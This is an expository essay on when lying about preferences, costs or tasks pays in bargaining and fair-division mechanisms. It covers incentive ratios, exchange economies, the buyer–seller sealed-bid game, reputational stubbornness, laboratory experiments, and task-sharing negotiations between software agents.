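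Under the Nash rule, the other voters lose very little from this lie. Voters who want only the park keep about half of the budget, and so do those who approve of the whole list. The liar gains so much because several people can benefit from the same project, whereas A could get more units only by taking them from B.

Aziz and colleagues prove that the ratio is still at least 2 if the rule maximises a different quantity, such as the sum of the voters' utilities, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. Mixing the Nash budget with an equal split among all projects can bring the ratio below 2, but reducing it substantially requires so much of the equal split that the rule loses the properties that made it attractive.

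### Rules that reward lying more

The ratio has no fixed limit under the other three rules that Aziz and colleagues examine. It grows in proportion to the number of projects under the egalitarian rule, and to the number of voters under the fair utilitarian and maximum payment rules.

The maximum payment rule gives each voter an equal share of the budget to spend. The project with the most supporters collects all their shares, those voters drop out, and the process repeats. Filling in one of their constructions with 100 voters shows how much a small lie can change:

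| Voters | Projects they approve of |
|---|---|
| 48 | b and c |
| 47 | a |
| 3 | a and b |
| 2 | c |

Project b has 51 supporters, so it goes first and takes 51% of the budget. Project a then gets 47%, and c gets the remaining 2%. Suppose one of the two voters who want only c pretends to like a as well. Projects a and b now tie at 51 supporters, and a goes first if the rule settles ties in its favour. The 48 voters who like both b and c still have their shares, which they now spend on c. Project c ends up with 49% of the budget instead of 2%, so the lie multiplies the voter's payoff by 24.5.

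For the egalitarian rule, Aziz and colleagues give an example with seven voters and three projects, a, b and c. Two voters approve of only a, three of a and b, one of b and c, and one of only c. The rule first makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible, so it splits the budget equally between a and c, and the voter who likes b and c gets 1/2. If she claims to like only b, each project has a voter who reports liking nothing else, so the rule gives each project a third. She now gets 2/3, which is 4/3 of her honest payoff. Her lie also helps the three voters who like both a and b, who rise from 1/2 to 2/3, but the three who like only a or only c fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

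Every voter's ideal payoff in this setting is the whole budget, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes the same choices as the egalitarian rule, apart from ties. If it also breaks ties the same way, its incentive ratio grows with the number of projects, even though the ratio never exceeds 2 for two parties.

To see how often such opportunities arise, Aziz and colleagues generated random votes in three ways. In the first, voters approved of each project independently with probability 0.3. In the second, voters and projects had positions in space, and voters approved of nearby projects. In the third, voters had noisy versions of a common ranking and approved of projects down to some cut-off. For each vote, the researchers found the lie that would most increase any one voter's payoff. The table shows the range of results across the three methods for 100 voters and ten projects.

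| Rule | Votes in which a lie would pay | Average factor for the most profitable lie |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | 1.11–1.18 |
| Egalitarian | 97–100% | 1.73–1.74 |
| Fair utilitarian | 70–92% | 1.10–1.17 |
| Maximum payment | 89–99% | 1.29–2.52 |

Under the Nash rule, somebody could almost always gain by lying, but usually not by much. The largest gains were typically around a factor of 1.5. The fair utilitarian rule did slightly better on average despite its poor worst case, although its largest gains were typically a factor of 2 to 3. Under the maximum payment rule, a liar in one vote could gain by a factor of 37. Under the egalitarian rule, a voter could gain substantially in most votes by free-riding, which means approving only the projects she liked that would otherwise get no money. All these figures assume the liar knows how everyone else voted, and they measure only the liar's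 gain.

### Markets, cakes and barter

The incentive ratio comes from research on Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a seller's goods. The buyers report their tastes, and the mechanism sets prices at which they demand exactly the goods available. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016) explain in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* that if the budgets are equal, the result is the same as under the Nash rule for a wide range of tastes.

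In an exchange economy, the parties arrive with goods and trade them. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2018) compares the known incentive ratios for Fisher markets with new results for exchange economies.

| Type of utility | Fisher market | Exchange economy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: goods can replace each other, like two brands of cola | 2 | No limit |
| Leontief: goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes | 2 | No limit |
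| Cobb–Douglas: a party spends a fixed fraction of its money on each good | $e^{1/e}$, about 1.445 | No limit |

The difference comes from how budgets are set. In a Fisher market, a lie can change prices but not how much money anyone has. In an exchange economy, a party's budget is the value of the goods it brings, so a liar can make itself richer and the other traders poorer by changing prices.

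In Polak's Cobb–Douglas example, trader 1 owns all of good 1 and trader 2 owns all of good 2. Trader 1 cares equally about both goods, and its utility is the square root of the product of the amounts it holds. Trader 2 spends only 2% of its income on good 1. With honest reports, trader 1 ends up with half of good 1 and 2% of good 2, for a utility of 0.1. If trader 1 claims to have no interest in good 2, the price of that good falls to zero and trader 2 can no longer buy anything. Trader 1 then gets all of both goods and a utility of 1, ten times what it gets with honest reports. This factor grows without limit as trader 2's interest in good 1 shrinks.

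This example depends on an oddity of Cobb–Douglas utility. Good 2 is worth nothing to trader 2 without some of good 1, so once trader 2 cannot buy good 1, it loses nothing by giving up all its goods.

Polak's examples for linear and Leontief utilities are weaker evidence that a trader gains by lying. Each example has several possible sets of market-clearing prices, and Polak's definition compares the worst outcome for an honest trader with the best outcome for a lying one. In the Leontief example, the supposedly false report is identical to the true one, so the whole gain comes from choosing different prices. Polak acknowledges that in the linear example the choice of prices may matter more than the trader's strategy.

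The results become less extreme if every trader owns some of every good and somebody wants each good. For Cobb–Douglas utilities, the ratio is then about 1.445 with two goods. With more goods, it is at most the number of goods. Polak gives a three-good example in which trader 1 owns 99% of good 1 and trader 2 owns 99% of goods 2 and 3. Trader 1 wants to spend 20% of its income on good 1, 30% on good 2 and 50% on good 3, but it reports 85%, 10% and 5%. By overstating its demand for the good it sells and understating its demand for the goods it buys, it raises its utility from 0.45 to 0.67, a factor of 1.5. On the same figures, trader 2's utility falls from 0.80 to 0.38, so the honest party again loses by a larger factor than the liar gains.

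In cake cutting, a liar can also change how the mechanism divides the resource. The cake stands for something like land, where some parts are worth more than others, and each party reports how much they value each part. Suppose a mechanism cuts the cake into pieces that, according to the reports, each party values uniformly, and then splits every piece evenly. A values the left half three times as much as the right, and B values the whole cake uniformly. If A is honest, he gets half of each side, and so half of the total value. If he instead claims to value the cake uniformly, the mechanism treats it as a single piece. When he knows that his share will come from the left, he can use this lie to get the whole left half, which is worth three quarters of the total to him.

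*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) proves that the Nash rule has a ratio of 2 even with this freedom. For two parties, it gives a mechanism with a ratio of only 4/3 that is also envy-free, meaning neither party prefers the other's share. If each party must receive a single connected piece, the ratio of any envy-free mechanism grows in proportion to the number of parties.

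### When only some lies are believable

The most harmful lies in the 100-unit example were reports that some divisions are worse than no deal. If a mechanism rejects such reports, Gómez's guarantee applies and an honest B keeps at least half of her ideal payoff under the Nash rule. The guarantee also lowers the limit on A's gain to 50%. After A's lie, $y$ is at least $y^*/2$, so the inequality for two parties implies that $x$ is at most $1.5x^*$.

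Under a stricter test, parties may report only concave utilities, which describe parties who are risk-averse or indifferent to risk. Suppose two parties are dividing one unit of a single good, everyone knows that both want more of it, and getting none is exactly as bad as no deal. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reports that Kannai (1977) and *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) both showed that under the Nash rule a party does best to report the least concave utility it can. Here that is a straight line, which is the best report whatever the other party says.

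The reason is in the condition that determines the Nash outcome. If A reports $u$, B reports $w$ and A gets a share $y$, the rule balances

$$\frac{u'(y)}{u(y)} = \frac{w'(1-y)}{w(1-y)}$$

Each side of the equation is the proportional increase in a party's reported utility from a little more of the good. The larger A's side is at each share, the more A gets. For a concave utility that starts at zero, $u'(y)/u(y)$ is at most $1/y$. A straight line reaches that limit at every share, so no other concave report gives A more.

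Suppose A is risk-averse, with true utility $\sqrt{y}$ for a share $y$, and B's utility is linear. If A is honest, the condition is $1/(2y) = 1/(1-y)$, and he gets 1/3. If he claims a linear utility, he gets 1/2. Lying raises his true utility by about 22% and cuts B's share by a quarter, from 2/3 to 1/2.

The incentive ratio can understate how much of the good changes hands. If A is much more risk-averse, with a utility of $y^{0.1}$, he gets 1/11 of the good by being honest and still gets 1/2 by claiming to be indifferent to risk. Lying makes his share five and a half times as large, but his utility rises by only 19% because he cares little about the extra amount. B's share falls from 10/11 to 1/2, so she loses 45% of her payoff.

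In the 100-unit example, A's true utility is already linear, so this test would leave him nothing to gain by lying. But the test alone would not catch a false cost, because a party who claims that a deal costs 98 units is also reporting a linear utility. That lie fails only because of the further assumption that getting none of the good is the same as no deal.

### Several goods

With several goods, a party can also lie about which ones it prefers. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) describes Spliddit, a website that asks people to distribute 1,000 points over the objects they want to divide. Suppose A and B each have 100 points to distribute over a painting and a clock, and they can share ownership of either. A's true values are 50 for each object, and B's are 80 for the painting and 20 for the clock. If both report honestly, the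 Nash rule gives A the clock and B the painting, for payoffs of 50 and 80.

If A instead reports 79 for the painting and 21 for the clock, he still gets the clock, along with about 37% of the painting. His true payoff rises to about 68, and B's falls to about 51. B's payoff can't fall much further, because the Nash rule gives each of $n$ parties at least $1/n$ of the value that party places on all the goods together, which is 50 points here.

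A small error would make the lie unprofitable. If A reports 81 and 19, he seems to care more about the painting than B does. The rule then gives him none of the clock and 62.5% of the painting, a share worth only 31 points to him. Bogomolnaia and colleagues observe that, under the Nash rule, whether a small lie should raise or lower a bid depends on the whole problem. Changing a bid on something the party does not get has no effect as long as the party still does not get it. Under an egalitarian rule that puts everyone's utilities on the same scale, a liar needs much less information, because it can exaggerate its interest in what it does not get and understate its interest in what it gets.

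Because the rule guarantees B 50 points, A can get at most goods that she values at 50. He wants the clock as much as the painting, but B values the clock at only 20. He can therefore get the clock and three eighths of the painting, which B values at 30, for a total true payoff of 68.75. His report of 79 and 21 gets him almost all of that. Because B honestly reports how little she cares about the clock, A can take it and still get part of the painting.

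Sobel analyses a game in which both parties may lie, but all reports must be concave. According to Kıbrıs, neither party has a report that is best whatever the other says. Sobel's main result proves that every equal-income market division, calculated from the parties' true preferences, is an equilibrium outcome of this game. In such a division, the parties have equal incomes and buy the goods at market-clearing prices, and neither can buy more of a good than exists. The result covers a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

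In one such equilibrium for the painting and the clock, both parties report 50 points for each object. Many divisions then look equally good, and the tie-breaking rule can give A the clock and B the painting, as it would if both had been honest. By claiming to value the clock at 50, B raises the clock's price from 20 to 50, which leaves A with nothing to spend on the painting.

Kıbrıs extends Sobel's result to exchange economies with any number of parties. His proof also limits what a single liar can get from an honest party with linear utility. If the rule is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than before, the liar cannot end up with goods worth more to the honest party than the goods the liar brought. In the barter example, the pear grower values an apple at two pears, so the apple grower's ten apples are worth 20 pears to him. If she gets all ten of his pears, she can therefore keep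 at most five of her apples. Her lie gets her all ten pears and lets her keep between four and five apples.

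## Lying without knowing the other side, and what happens when both lie

Most of the lies so far relied on knowing what the other party wanted. A's claim of a 98-unit cost would have left him with nothing if he had misjudged B by a few units. But most bargainers have to guess. A used-car buyer, for instance, rarely knows the lowest price the seller would take.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed this problem for one buyer, one seller and one object. In the standard example, the object is worth $v$ to the buyer and $c$ to the seller. Each knows only their own value and considers the other's equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Both submit sealed reports of their values. If the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two reports. Otherwise they do not trade, and neither gains anything.

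The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all choose the midpoint price, because it gives both parties the same apparent gain. A buyer who understates his value therefore tells much the same lie as A told when he invented a cost.

### The best lie against an honest seller

Suppose the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller honestly reports a cost of 0.3. If the buyer is honest too, the price is 0.6 and each gains 0.3. If the buyer reports 0.6 instead, the price falls to 0.45, so he gains 0.45 and the seller gains 0.15. But the buyer does not know the seller's cost. If it is 0.7, an honest report would bring each of them 0.1, while a report of 0.6 would prevent the trade and leave both with nothing.

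If the buyer raises his report $b$ slightly, he also trades with sellers whose cost is just above $b$, and he gains $v - b$ from each of those trades. But he pays half of the increase on every trade he would have made anyway, and the chance of such a trade is $b$. At his best report these effects balance, so $v - b = b/2$, which gives $b = 2v/3$.

His expected gain from any report $b$ up to 1 is

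$$\int_0^b \left(v - \frac{b + c}{2}\right) dc = vb - \frac{3b^2}{4}$$

and the seller's is $b^2/4$. The table compares honesty with this lie, and with the lie of a buyer who knows the seller's cost.

| Buyer's report | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, $v$ | $v^2/4$ | $v^2/4$ | $v^2/2$ |
| $2v/3$, without knowing $c$ | $v^2/3$ | $v^2/9$ | $4v^2/9$ |
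| $c$, if it is below $v$ | $v^2/2$ | 0 | $v^2/2$ |

A buyer who knows the seller's cost $c$ reports a value of exactly $c$, pays her just enough to cover her cost, and keeps the whole gain from the trade. Every worthwhile trade still happens, so his lie takes her share of the gain without reducing the total.

A buyer who lies without knowing $c$ raises his payoff by a third instead of doubling it, and the seller keeps four ninths of what she would have had if he had been honest. Unlike when he knows $c$, part of her loss benefits nobody, because a third of the worthwhile trades fail. Those trades have the least to gain, so the joint value falls by only a ninth, but this lost value still accounts for two fifths of the seller's loss.

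Stuart_Armstrong left open whether it is still rational to lie to an opponent whose preferences are unknown. In this example it is, because any report between $v/3$ and $v$ gains the buyer more than honesty does. If he reports less than $v/3$, he loses so many trades that he would do better by telling the truth.

### Partial knowledge

Bargainers often have a rough idea of the other side's position. Suppose the buyer knows that the seller's cost is somewhere between $l$ and $h$, with every value in that range equally likely. The same reasoning now gives

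$$b = \frac{2v + l}{3}$$

unless this is more than $h$. In that case he reports $h$, because a report of $h$ already secures a trade with every possible seller.

If a buyer's value is 0.9 and he knows only that the seller's cost is between 0.2 and 0.4, he reports a value of 0.4. They are certain to trade, and on average he gains 0.55 and she gains 0.05. If he had been honest, each would have gained 0.3 on average, and if he had known her exact cost, he would have gained 0.6 on average. A rough estimate of her cost is therefore almost as useful to him as the exact figure, and his lie does not reduce their combined gain.

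He can be this safe only because his value is far above any cost she might have. If his value were 0.45, he would report about 0.37 and risk losing the trade, even though he knows it is worthwhile whatever her cost is.

When the parties divide several goods, a badly informed liar can also end up with the wrong ones. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, describe a party who pretends to want a good because the other side values it highly, and who may be left with most of that good instead of the one he prefers. This happened to A with the painting and the clock when he claimed that the painting was worth 81 points to him instead of 79. Pratt and Zeckhauser wondered whether such distortions explain why some professors teach less than they would willingly accept and earn less than they would like.

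### When both sides lie

A seller can lie too, by overstating her cost. Armstrong suggested studying several rounds of lying and counter-lying to see whether they settle down. In this example they settle down quickly.

Suppose the buyer starts by reporting $2v/3$, the best lie against an honest seller. He then never reports more than 2/3. If the seller knows this, the same calculation with the roles reversed tells her to report $2c/3 + 2/9$. She now never reports less than 2/9, so the buyer can no longer hope for a very low price, and his best report rises to $2v/3 + 2/27$. The adjustments keep shrinking, and the reports approach

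$$\text{buyer: } \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12} \qquad\qquad \text{seller: } \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

This is the linear equilibrium of Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) observe in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that the parties lie more when a trade is more likely. A buyer with a value of 1 understates it by 1/4, while a buyer with a value of 1/4 reports it truthfully.

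With these reports, the parties trade only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.2, they report about 0.62 and 0.38 and trade at 0.5, the same price as if both had been honest. The two lies cancel, as they did in the tariff negotiation. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, they report about 0.48 and 0.52, so they do not trade, and each misses the gain of 0.1 they would have made if both had been honest.

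On average, about 84% (27/32) of the possible value survives. Ausubel and colleagues note that no voluntary mechanism without an outside subsidy could preserve more in this example, a limit from Myerson and Satterthwaite's work.

They also point out that, with probability 7/32, a trade would be worthwhile but the gain is less than 1/4, so the mechanism requires both parties to walk away. The equilibrium reports reveal the true value and cost, so the parties can then see that they have missed a good deal. If they expected to reopen talks in such cases, they would have less to fear from a failed trade and more reason to exaggerate.

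Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, note that the game has infinitely many equilibria besides the linear one. In the worst of them, the buyer always reports 0 and the seller always reports 1, so they never trade, and neither can do better by making more reasonable reports alone.

### In what sense this is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do, both end up worse off than if neither had. The next table gives payoffs averaged over all possible values and costs. The "one-sided lie" is the best lie against an honest party, where the buyer reports $2v/3$ or the seller reports $2c/3 + 1/3$.

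| Reports | Payoffs | Share of possible value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1/12 each (0.083) | 0 |
| One party tells the one-sided lie | Liar 1/9 (0.111), honest party 1/27 (0.037) | 11% |
| Both tell the one-sided lie | 1/24 each (0.042) | 50% |
| Both tell the equilibrium lie | 9/128 each (0.070) | 16% |

If honesty and the one-sided lie are the only options, the game is a prisoner's dilemma on average. Lying raises a party's average payoff from 1/12 to 1/9 against an honest party, and from 1/27 to 1/24 against a liar. Each party therefore has a reason to lie whatever the other does, but if both lie, they lose half of the possible value. They lose much less in equilibrium because each allows for the other's lie.

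The averages describe the parties' prospects before they learn their own value or cost. Once they know it, some of them prefer a world in which everybody lies. If both sides are honest, a buyer with value $v$ expects $v^2/4$. In the linear equilibrium he expects

$$\frac{(v - 1/4)^2}{2}$$

if his value is at least 1/4, and nothing otherwise. The second amount is larger when $v$ is above about 0.854. A buyer with a value of 1 expects 0.281 when both lie and 0.25 when both are honest, because he gains more from understating his value than he loses from the seller's lie. For the most eager buyers, and likewise for the sellers with the lowest costs, this is not a prisoner's dilemma.

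Mutual lying is harder to escape than the usual prisoner's dilemma, where each party can see afterwards what the other did. A seller who receives a low report can't tell whether the buyer lied or simply didn't want the object much, so a promise to be honest would be hard to enforce.

### Fully informed liars, and small lies

Two liars who know everything about each other can do even worse. According to Armstrong, if both declare that every deal except their own favourite is worse than no deal, they usually end up at the disagreement point, because no deal looks acceptable to both. The exception is when both have the same favourite.

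The same thing happens to a buyer and a seller who both lie. If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's cost is 0.3, a fully informed buyer reports 0.3 and a fully informed seller reports 0.9, so they do not trade and lose the whole gain of 0.6. If only one of them lied this way, they would still trade and none of the gain would be lost.

Neither liar can gain by changing only its own report. To get a trade, the buyer would have to report at least 0.9 and pay at least 0.9, which would leave no gain. The seller would have to report 0.3 or less and would gain nothing either. These lies are therefore an equilibrium, though a bad one. In a better equilibrium, both report 0.6 and trade at that price. But both reporting any other price between 0.3 and 0.9 would also be an equilibrium, and without some way to agree on a price, they may fail to trade.

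Armstrong also asked whether small lies have only small effects. If they do, a party with a good estimate of the other side's preferences would be fairly safe, because it could reject any report far from the estimate. The buyer–seller example is encouraging. A buyer who understates his value by 10% to an honest seller raises his expected payoff by 17% and lowers hers by 19%, while the joint value falls by only 1%. If he understates it by 20%, the joint value falls by 4%. The share of joint value lost is the square of the fraction by which he understates his value, so small lies mainly move money from one party to the other.

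This does not hold for every bargaining problem. In the painting and clock example, changing A's report by two points cut his payoff by more than half, because it changed which party appeared to want the painting more.

### Delay, and pretending to be stubborn

In the examples so far, the parties get one chance to agree. In a strike or a lawsuit they can keep talking, but waiting is costly, so breakdown is often a delay in reaching agreement.

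Ausubel and colleagues explain that the possibility of lying can be enough to cause delay. A buyer who really places a low value on an object cannot convince the seller by saying so, because an eager buyer would say the same. He can convince her by turning down her offers and waiting, since an eager buyer loses more from a late deal and would accept sooner. He therefore has to give up the benefit of an earlier deal to prove that he is telling the truth.

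A party can also mislead the other side about how stubborn it is. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, trace this idea to a 1991 argument by the economist Roger Myerson. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and B thinks there is a small chance that A will never accept less than 70. A would in fact accept less, but pretends otherwise by demanding 70 and refusing every lower offer.

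B will keep resisting only if she thinks A is likely to give in soon. Each time he does not, she becomes more confident that he really is stubborn, and eventually she accepts. If the parties can make offers frequently, she has little to gain by waiting, so she accepts almost immediately. Myerson showed that when both parties are patient, A can expect close to 70 units, even if delay hurts him more than it hurts her. When only one party might be pretending to be stubborn, the honest party loses a great deal, but delay destroys little value.

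Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied what happens when both sides can do this. Suppose that A and B each demand 60 of the 100 units and that each has a 10% chance of being truly stubborn. Every day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1% to both of them. The negotiation then becomes a war of attrition:

1. A can concede at any time and take the 40 units that B's demand leaves him. Waiting another day costs him 1% of that, or 0.4 units.
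2. If B concedes first, he gets 60 units instead of 40. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 2% chance that she will concede that day.
3. B is in the same position. In equilibrium, each concedes at a rate of 2% a day, which leaves the other just willing to wait.
4. As the days pass, each becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn. After about 115 days, any party who was only pretending has conceded. If both are still holding out, both are truly stubborn and they will never agree.

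Half of these disputes last longer than 17 days. A party that is only pretending gets 40 units on average, the same as it would have got by conceding on the first day. An immediate even split would have given each party 50.

In general, if A and B demand shares $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ and delay costs A a fraction $r_A$ of his payoff per day, B must concede at the rate

$$\lambda_B = \frac{r_A (1 - \alpha_B)}{\alpha_A + \alpha_B - 1}$$

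A larger demand weakens the party who makes it. If B demands 70 while A still demands 60, A would get only 30 units by conceding, so he loses less by waiting. B needs to concede at only 1% a day to keep him waiting, while A has to concede at about 1.33%. B's refusals are therefore weaker evidence that she is stubborn.

But both parties must become convinced of each other's stubbornness at the same time, because a pretender gives up as soon as she is sure her opponent never will. For B's reputation to catch up, she has to concede at the start with a probability of about 44%. A can then expect about 43 units and B, if she is pretending, 40.

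Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as truly stubborn parties become rare, if the parties have a wide enough range of demands to imitate. In the example with demands of 60 and 70, if only one person in a million were stubborn, B would concede immediately with about 97% probability. The parties' shares then depend on their patience, so if A is twice as impatient as B, he gets half as much as she does.

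Abreu and Gul treat stubbornness as a fixed way of behaving, not as a preference. But Fanning and Wolitzky describe a later model by Deepal Basak in which the stubborn parties have high minimum requirements and prefer no deal to any smaller share. Parties with lower requirements imitate them, and the same war of attrition follows. Pretending to be stubborn in this model amounts to a false claim about preferences, much like A's invented cost.

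### How people behave in experiments

When lying benefits them, people lie roughly as the theory predicts. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism*, Daniel, Seale and Rapoport (1998) had people play the buyer–seller game for 50 rounds, and individual buyers' and sellers' reports agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

Parco and Murphy tested whether people stop lying when they cannot gain from it. Forty students played 50 rounds with randomly changing partners. Buyers had values between 0 and 200, and sellers had costs between 0 and 100. The experimenters added a bonus to each trade, so that the buyer earned his value minus the seller's report and the seller earned the buyer's report minus her cost. A player's own report determined only whether a trade took place, not how much that player earned from it, and the experimenters stated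 this plainly in the instructions. Shading a report could therefore lose a player a profitable trade but never make a trade more profitable for that player.

The table compares these students with an earlier group who played without a bonus. It counts a report as shaded if it differed from the truth by more than five units in the player's favour.

| | No bonus | Bonus, plainly explained |
|---|---|---|
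| Buyers' reports: shaded | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Buyers' reports: exactly honest | 9.7% | 30.9% |
| Sellers' reports: shaded | 81.2% | 40.5% |
| Sellers' reports: exactly honest | 2.5% | 22.2% |

The players became much more honest, but they still shaded more than 40% of their reports. They completed about 89% of the worthwhile trades, whereas they would have completed all of them if everyone had been fully honest.

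The sellers' figures are better evidence than the buyers' that people were harming themselves. A buyer with a value of 150 could safely report 100, since no honest seller would ask for more. This would not raise his own earnings but would lower the seller's, and Parco and Murphy think several buyers did it deliberately.

Confusion explains part of the rest. An earlier experiment by Parco and Amnon Rapoport used the same payoffs, but its instructions listed the bonus separately, which hid the fact that a player's own report did not affect the earnings from a trade. Players completed only about 80% of the worthwhile trades.

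Parco and Murphy suggest that people may have a "hard wired" tendency to misstate their values when they bargain. That goes further than their results can support, because the sellers were still learning. A line fitted to honest reports against true values would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of zero. The sellers' line moved closer to this, from a slope of 0.72 and an intercept of 28.5 in the first 25 rounds to a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of 17.8 in the last 25. In a longer experiment, their reports might have become more honest.

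People also imitate stubborn opponents. In their own *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014) tested Abreu and Gul's model by mixing human players with computer players that never changed their demands. The people didn't know which kind of opponent they faced. Fanning and Wolitzky report that people made the computer's demand more often than when all the players were human, but many still asked for an even split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts.

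In theory, pretending to be stubborn should stop helping if both sides can leave for something better than a stubborn opponent offers, because convincing the other side would only make it leave. In a laboratory test by Heggedal and colleagues, described by Fanning and Wolitzky, players imitated aggressive demands less often when they could leave. But the total value preserved was no higher, because they left too many negotiations that could have succeeded.

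## Lies about tasks and costs when software agents share work

In most of the lies described so far, a party misstated how much it wanted something, but a party can also misstate how much work it has to do. This matters when people save effort by pooling their tasks, as neighbours do when they take turns driving their children to school.

The computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein developed a theory of lies about tasks and costs for software agents, programs that negotiate for their owners. They had in mind cases like two rival telephone companies whose computers agree to carry some of each other's traffic. Each company writes its own program, so nobody can require the programs to be honest. Their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) is about designing rules for such negotiations.

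### Two postmen

*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) considers two postmen, A and B, who start at the same post office, each with a bag of letters. They must deliver the letters and return. Each postman's only concern is how far he walks, and they can exchange letters before setting out. If they fail to agree, each delivers his own letters, so a postman's gain from a deal is the distance it saves him.

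They can make three kinds of deal:

- A pure deal divides the letters between them.
- A mixed deal divides the letters into two bundles and uses a lottery to decide who takes which. The odds need not be even.
- An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one bundle contains every letter, so the loser of the lottery does all the work.

One round trip for all the letters is never longer than two separate trips combined. So if the postmen care only about the average distance they walk, then for any mixed deal, some all-or-nothing deal is at least as good for both.

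They negotiate by a procedure called the monotonic concession protocol:

1. Both announce which letters they have.
2. Both propose a deal at the same time. An offer must be Pareto-efficient and leave neither postman worse off than working alone.
3. In each later round, each postman either repeats his last offer or makes one that is better for the other. He cannot take back a concession.
4. They have a deal as soon as one postman offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both do so in the same round, the offer with the higher product of gains wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
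5. If neither concedes in the same round, the talks end and each delivers his own letters.

To decide who should concede, each postman compares what he would lose by accepting the other's offer with what he would lose if the talks failed. For A, the ratio is

$$\text{risk}_A = \frac{\text{A's gain from his own offer} - \text{A's gain from B's offer}}{\text{A's gain from his own offer}}$$

The postman with the lower ratio has more to lose if they fail to agree, so he concedes just enough that the other must concede next. Suppose they can save 8 units of walking. A's offer would save him 7 and B 1, while B's offer would save A 2 and B 6. A would lose 5 of his 7 units by accepting B's offer, and B would lose 5 of his 6 by accepting A's. A's ratio of 5/7 is lower than B's 5/6, so A concedes. The lower ratio always belongs to the postman whose offer has the lower product of gains, which here is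 7 for A's offer and 12 for B's. The concessions therefore lead to the highest possible product, which is the outcome of the Nash rule. If the postmen can use lotteries, that outcome splits the saving equally.

The lie comes in the first step, because the rest of the procedure treats the announced letters as the real ones.

### A hidden letter

In the 1989 paper's example, the streets form a ring 8 units long. Postman B has one letter, for the address directly opposite the post office. Postman A has two letters, one for an address 1 unit from the post office and one for an address 3 units away in the other direction. Each would have to walk 8 units to deliver his own letters, but one trip around the ring delivers all three, so sharing the work saves 8 units.

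Suppose the postmen negotiate over pure deals and both are honest. The only efficient deals give one of them all the work, so they toss a coin. Each saves 4 units on average.

Suppose A hides his letter for the near address. He then seems to need only 6 units to deliver his other letter, so he can refuse any deal that sends him to B's address, a round trip of 8 units. B has to go there anyway and can pass A's declared address on his way around the ring. In the only efficient deal left, B delivers both declared letters and saves nothing. A walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6.

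The same lie fails if they use all-or-nothing deals. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the distances they would apparently walk alone, and $c$ the length of the joint round. To split the apparent saving equally, A must do the whole round with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c_A - c_B}{2c}$$

By hiding the letter, A lowers $c_A$ from 8 to 6 and his probability of doing the round from 1/2 to 3/8. This saves him an average of 1 unit. But with probability 5/8, B does the round and A has to walk 2 units to deliver the hidden letter himself, which adds 1.25 units on average.

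| Type of deal | A's report | A saves | B saves | Joint saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | The truth | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Pure | Hides a letter | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All-or-nothing | The truth | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All-or-nothing | Hides a letter | 3.75 | 3 | 6.75 |

Both lies reduce the joint saving, because A may have to make a trip that B could have made at no extra cost.

### Which lies pay for which kinds of work

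Besides hiding a task, an agent can invent one. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) distinguishes two kinds of invented task. A phantom is a task the agent cannot produce if asked, such as a letter that does not exist. A decoy is one it can produce, perhaps by writing the letter itself.

Whether these lies benefit the liar depends on how costs change when agents combine their tasks. Let $c(X)$ be the cost of doing a set of tasks $X$. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three classes of work, each of which includes the next.

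Work is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately:

$$c(X \cup Y) \le c(X) + c(Y)$$

The postmen's work is subadditive because a postman can always make one round trip after the other. It would not be subadditive if postmen could stop at their last address. If two addresses were each 1 unit from the starting point in opposite directions, visiting either one would then take 1 unit of travel, but visiting both would take 3.

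Work is concave if an extra set of tasks never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If $Y$ contains all of $X$, then

$$c(Y \cup Z) - c(Y) \le c(X \cup Z) - c(X)$$

Searching a shared database is an example of concave work. One agent may want the records of female employees who earn over $50,000, and another the records of female employees with more than three children. Both need the list of female employees, and an agent can reuse it without extra work. The postmen's work is not always concave, because an address on the way in a short round may be out of the way in a longer one. It is concave if the streets never form a loop.

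Work is modular if only the overlap between the sets affects the cost of combining them:

$$c(X \cup Y) = c(X) + c(Y) - c(X \cap Y)$$

Sending faxes is modular if an agent pays for each connection and can then send any number of pages. A connection to London costs the same whether or not the agent also has faxes for Paris.

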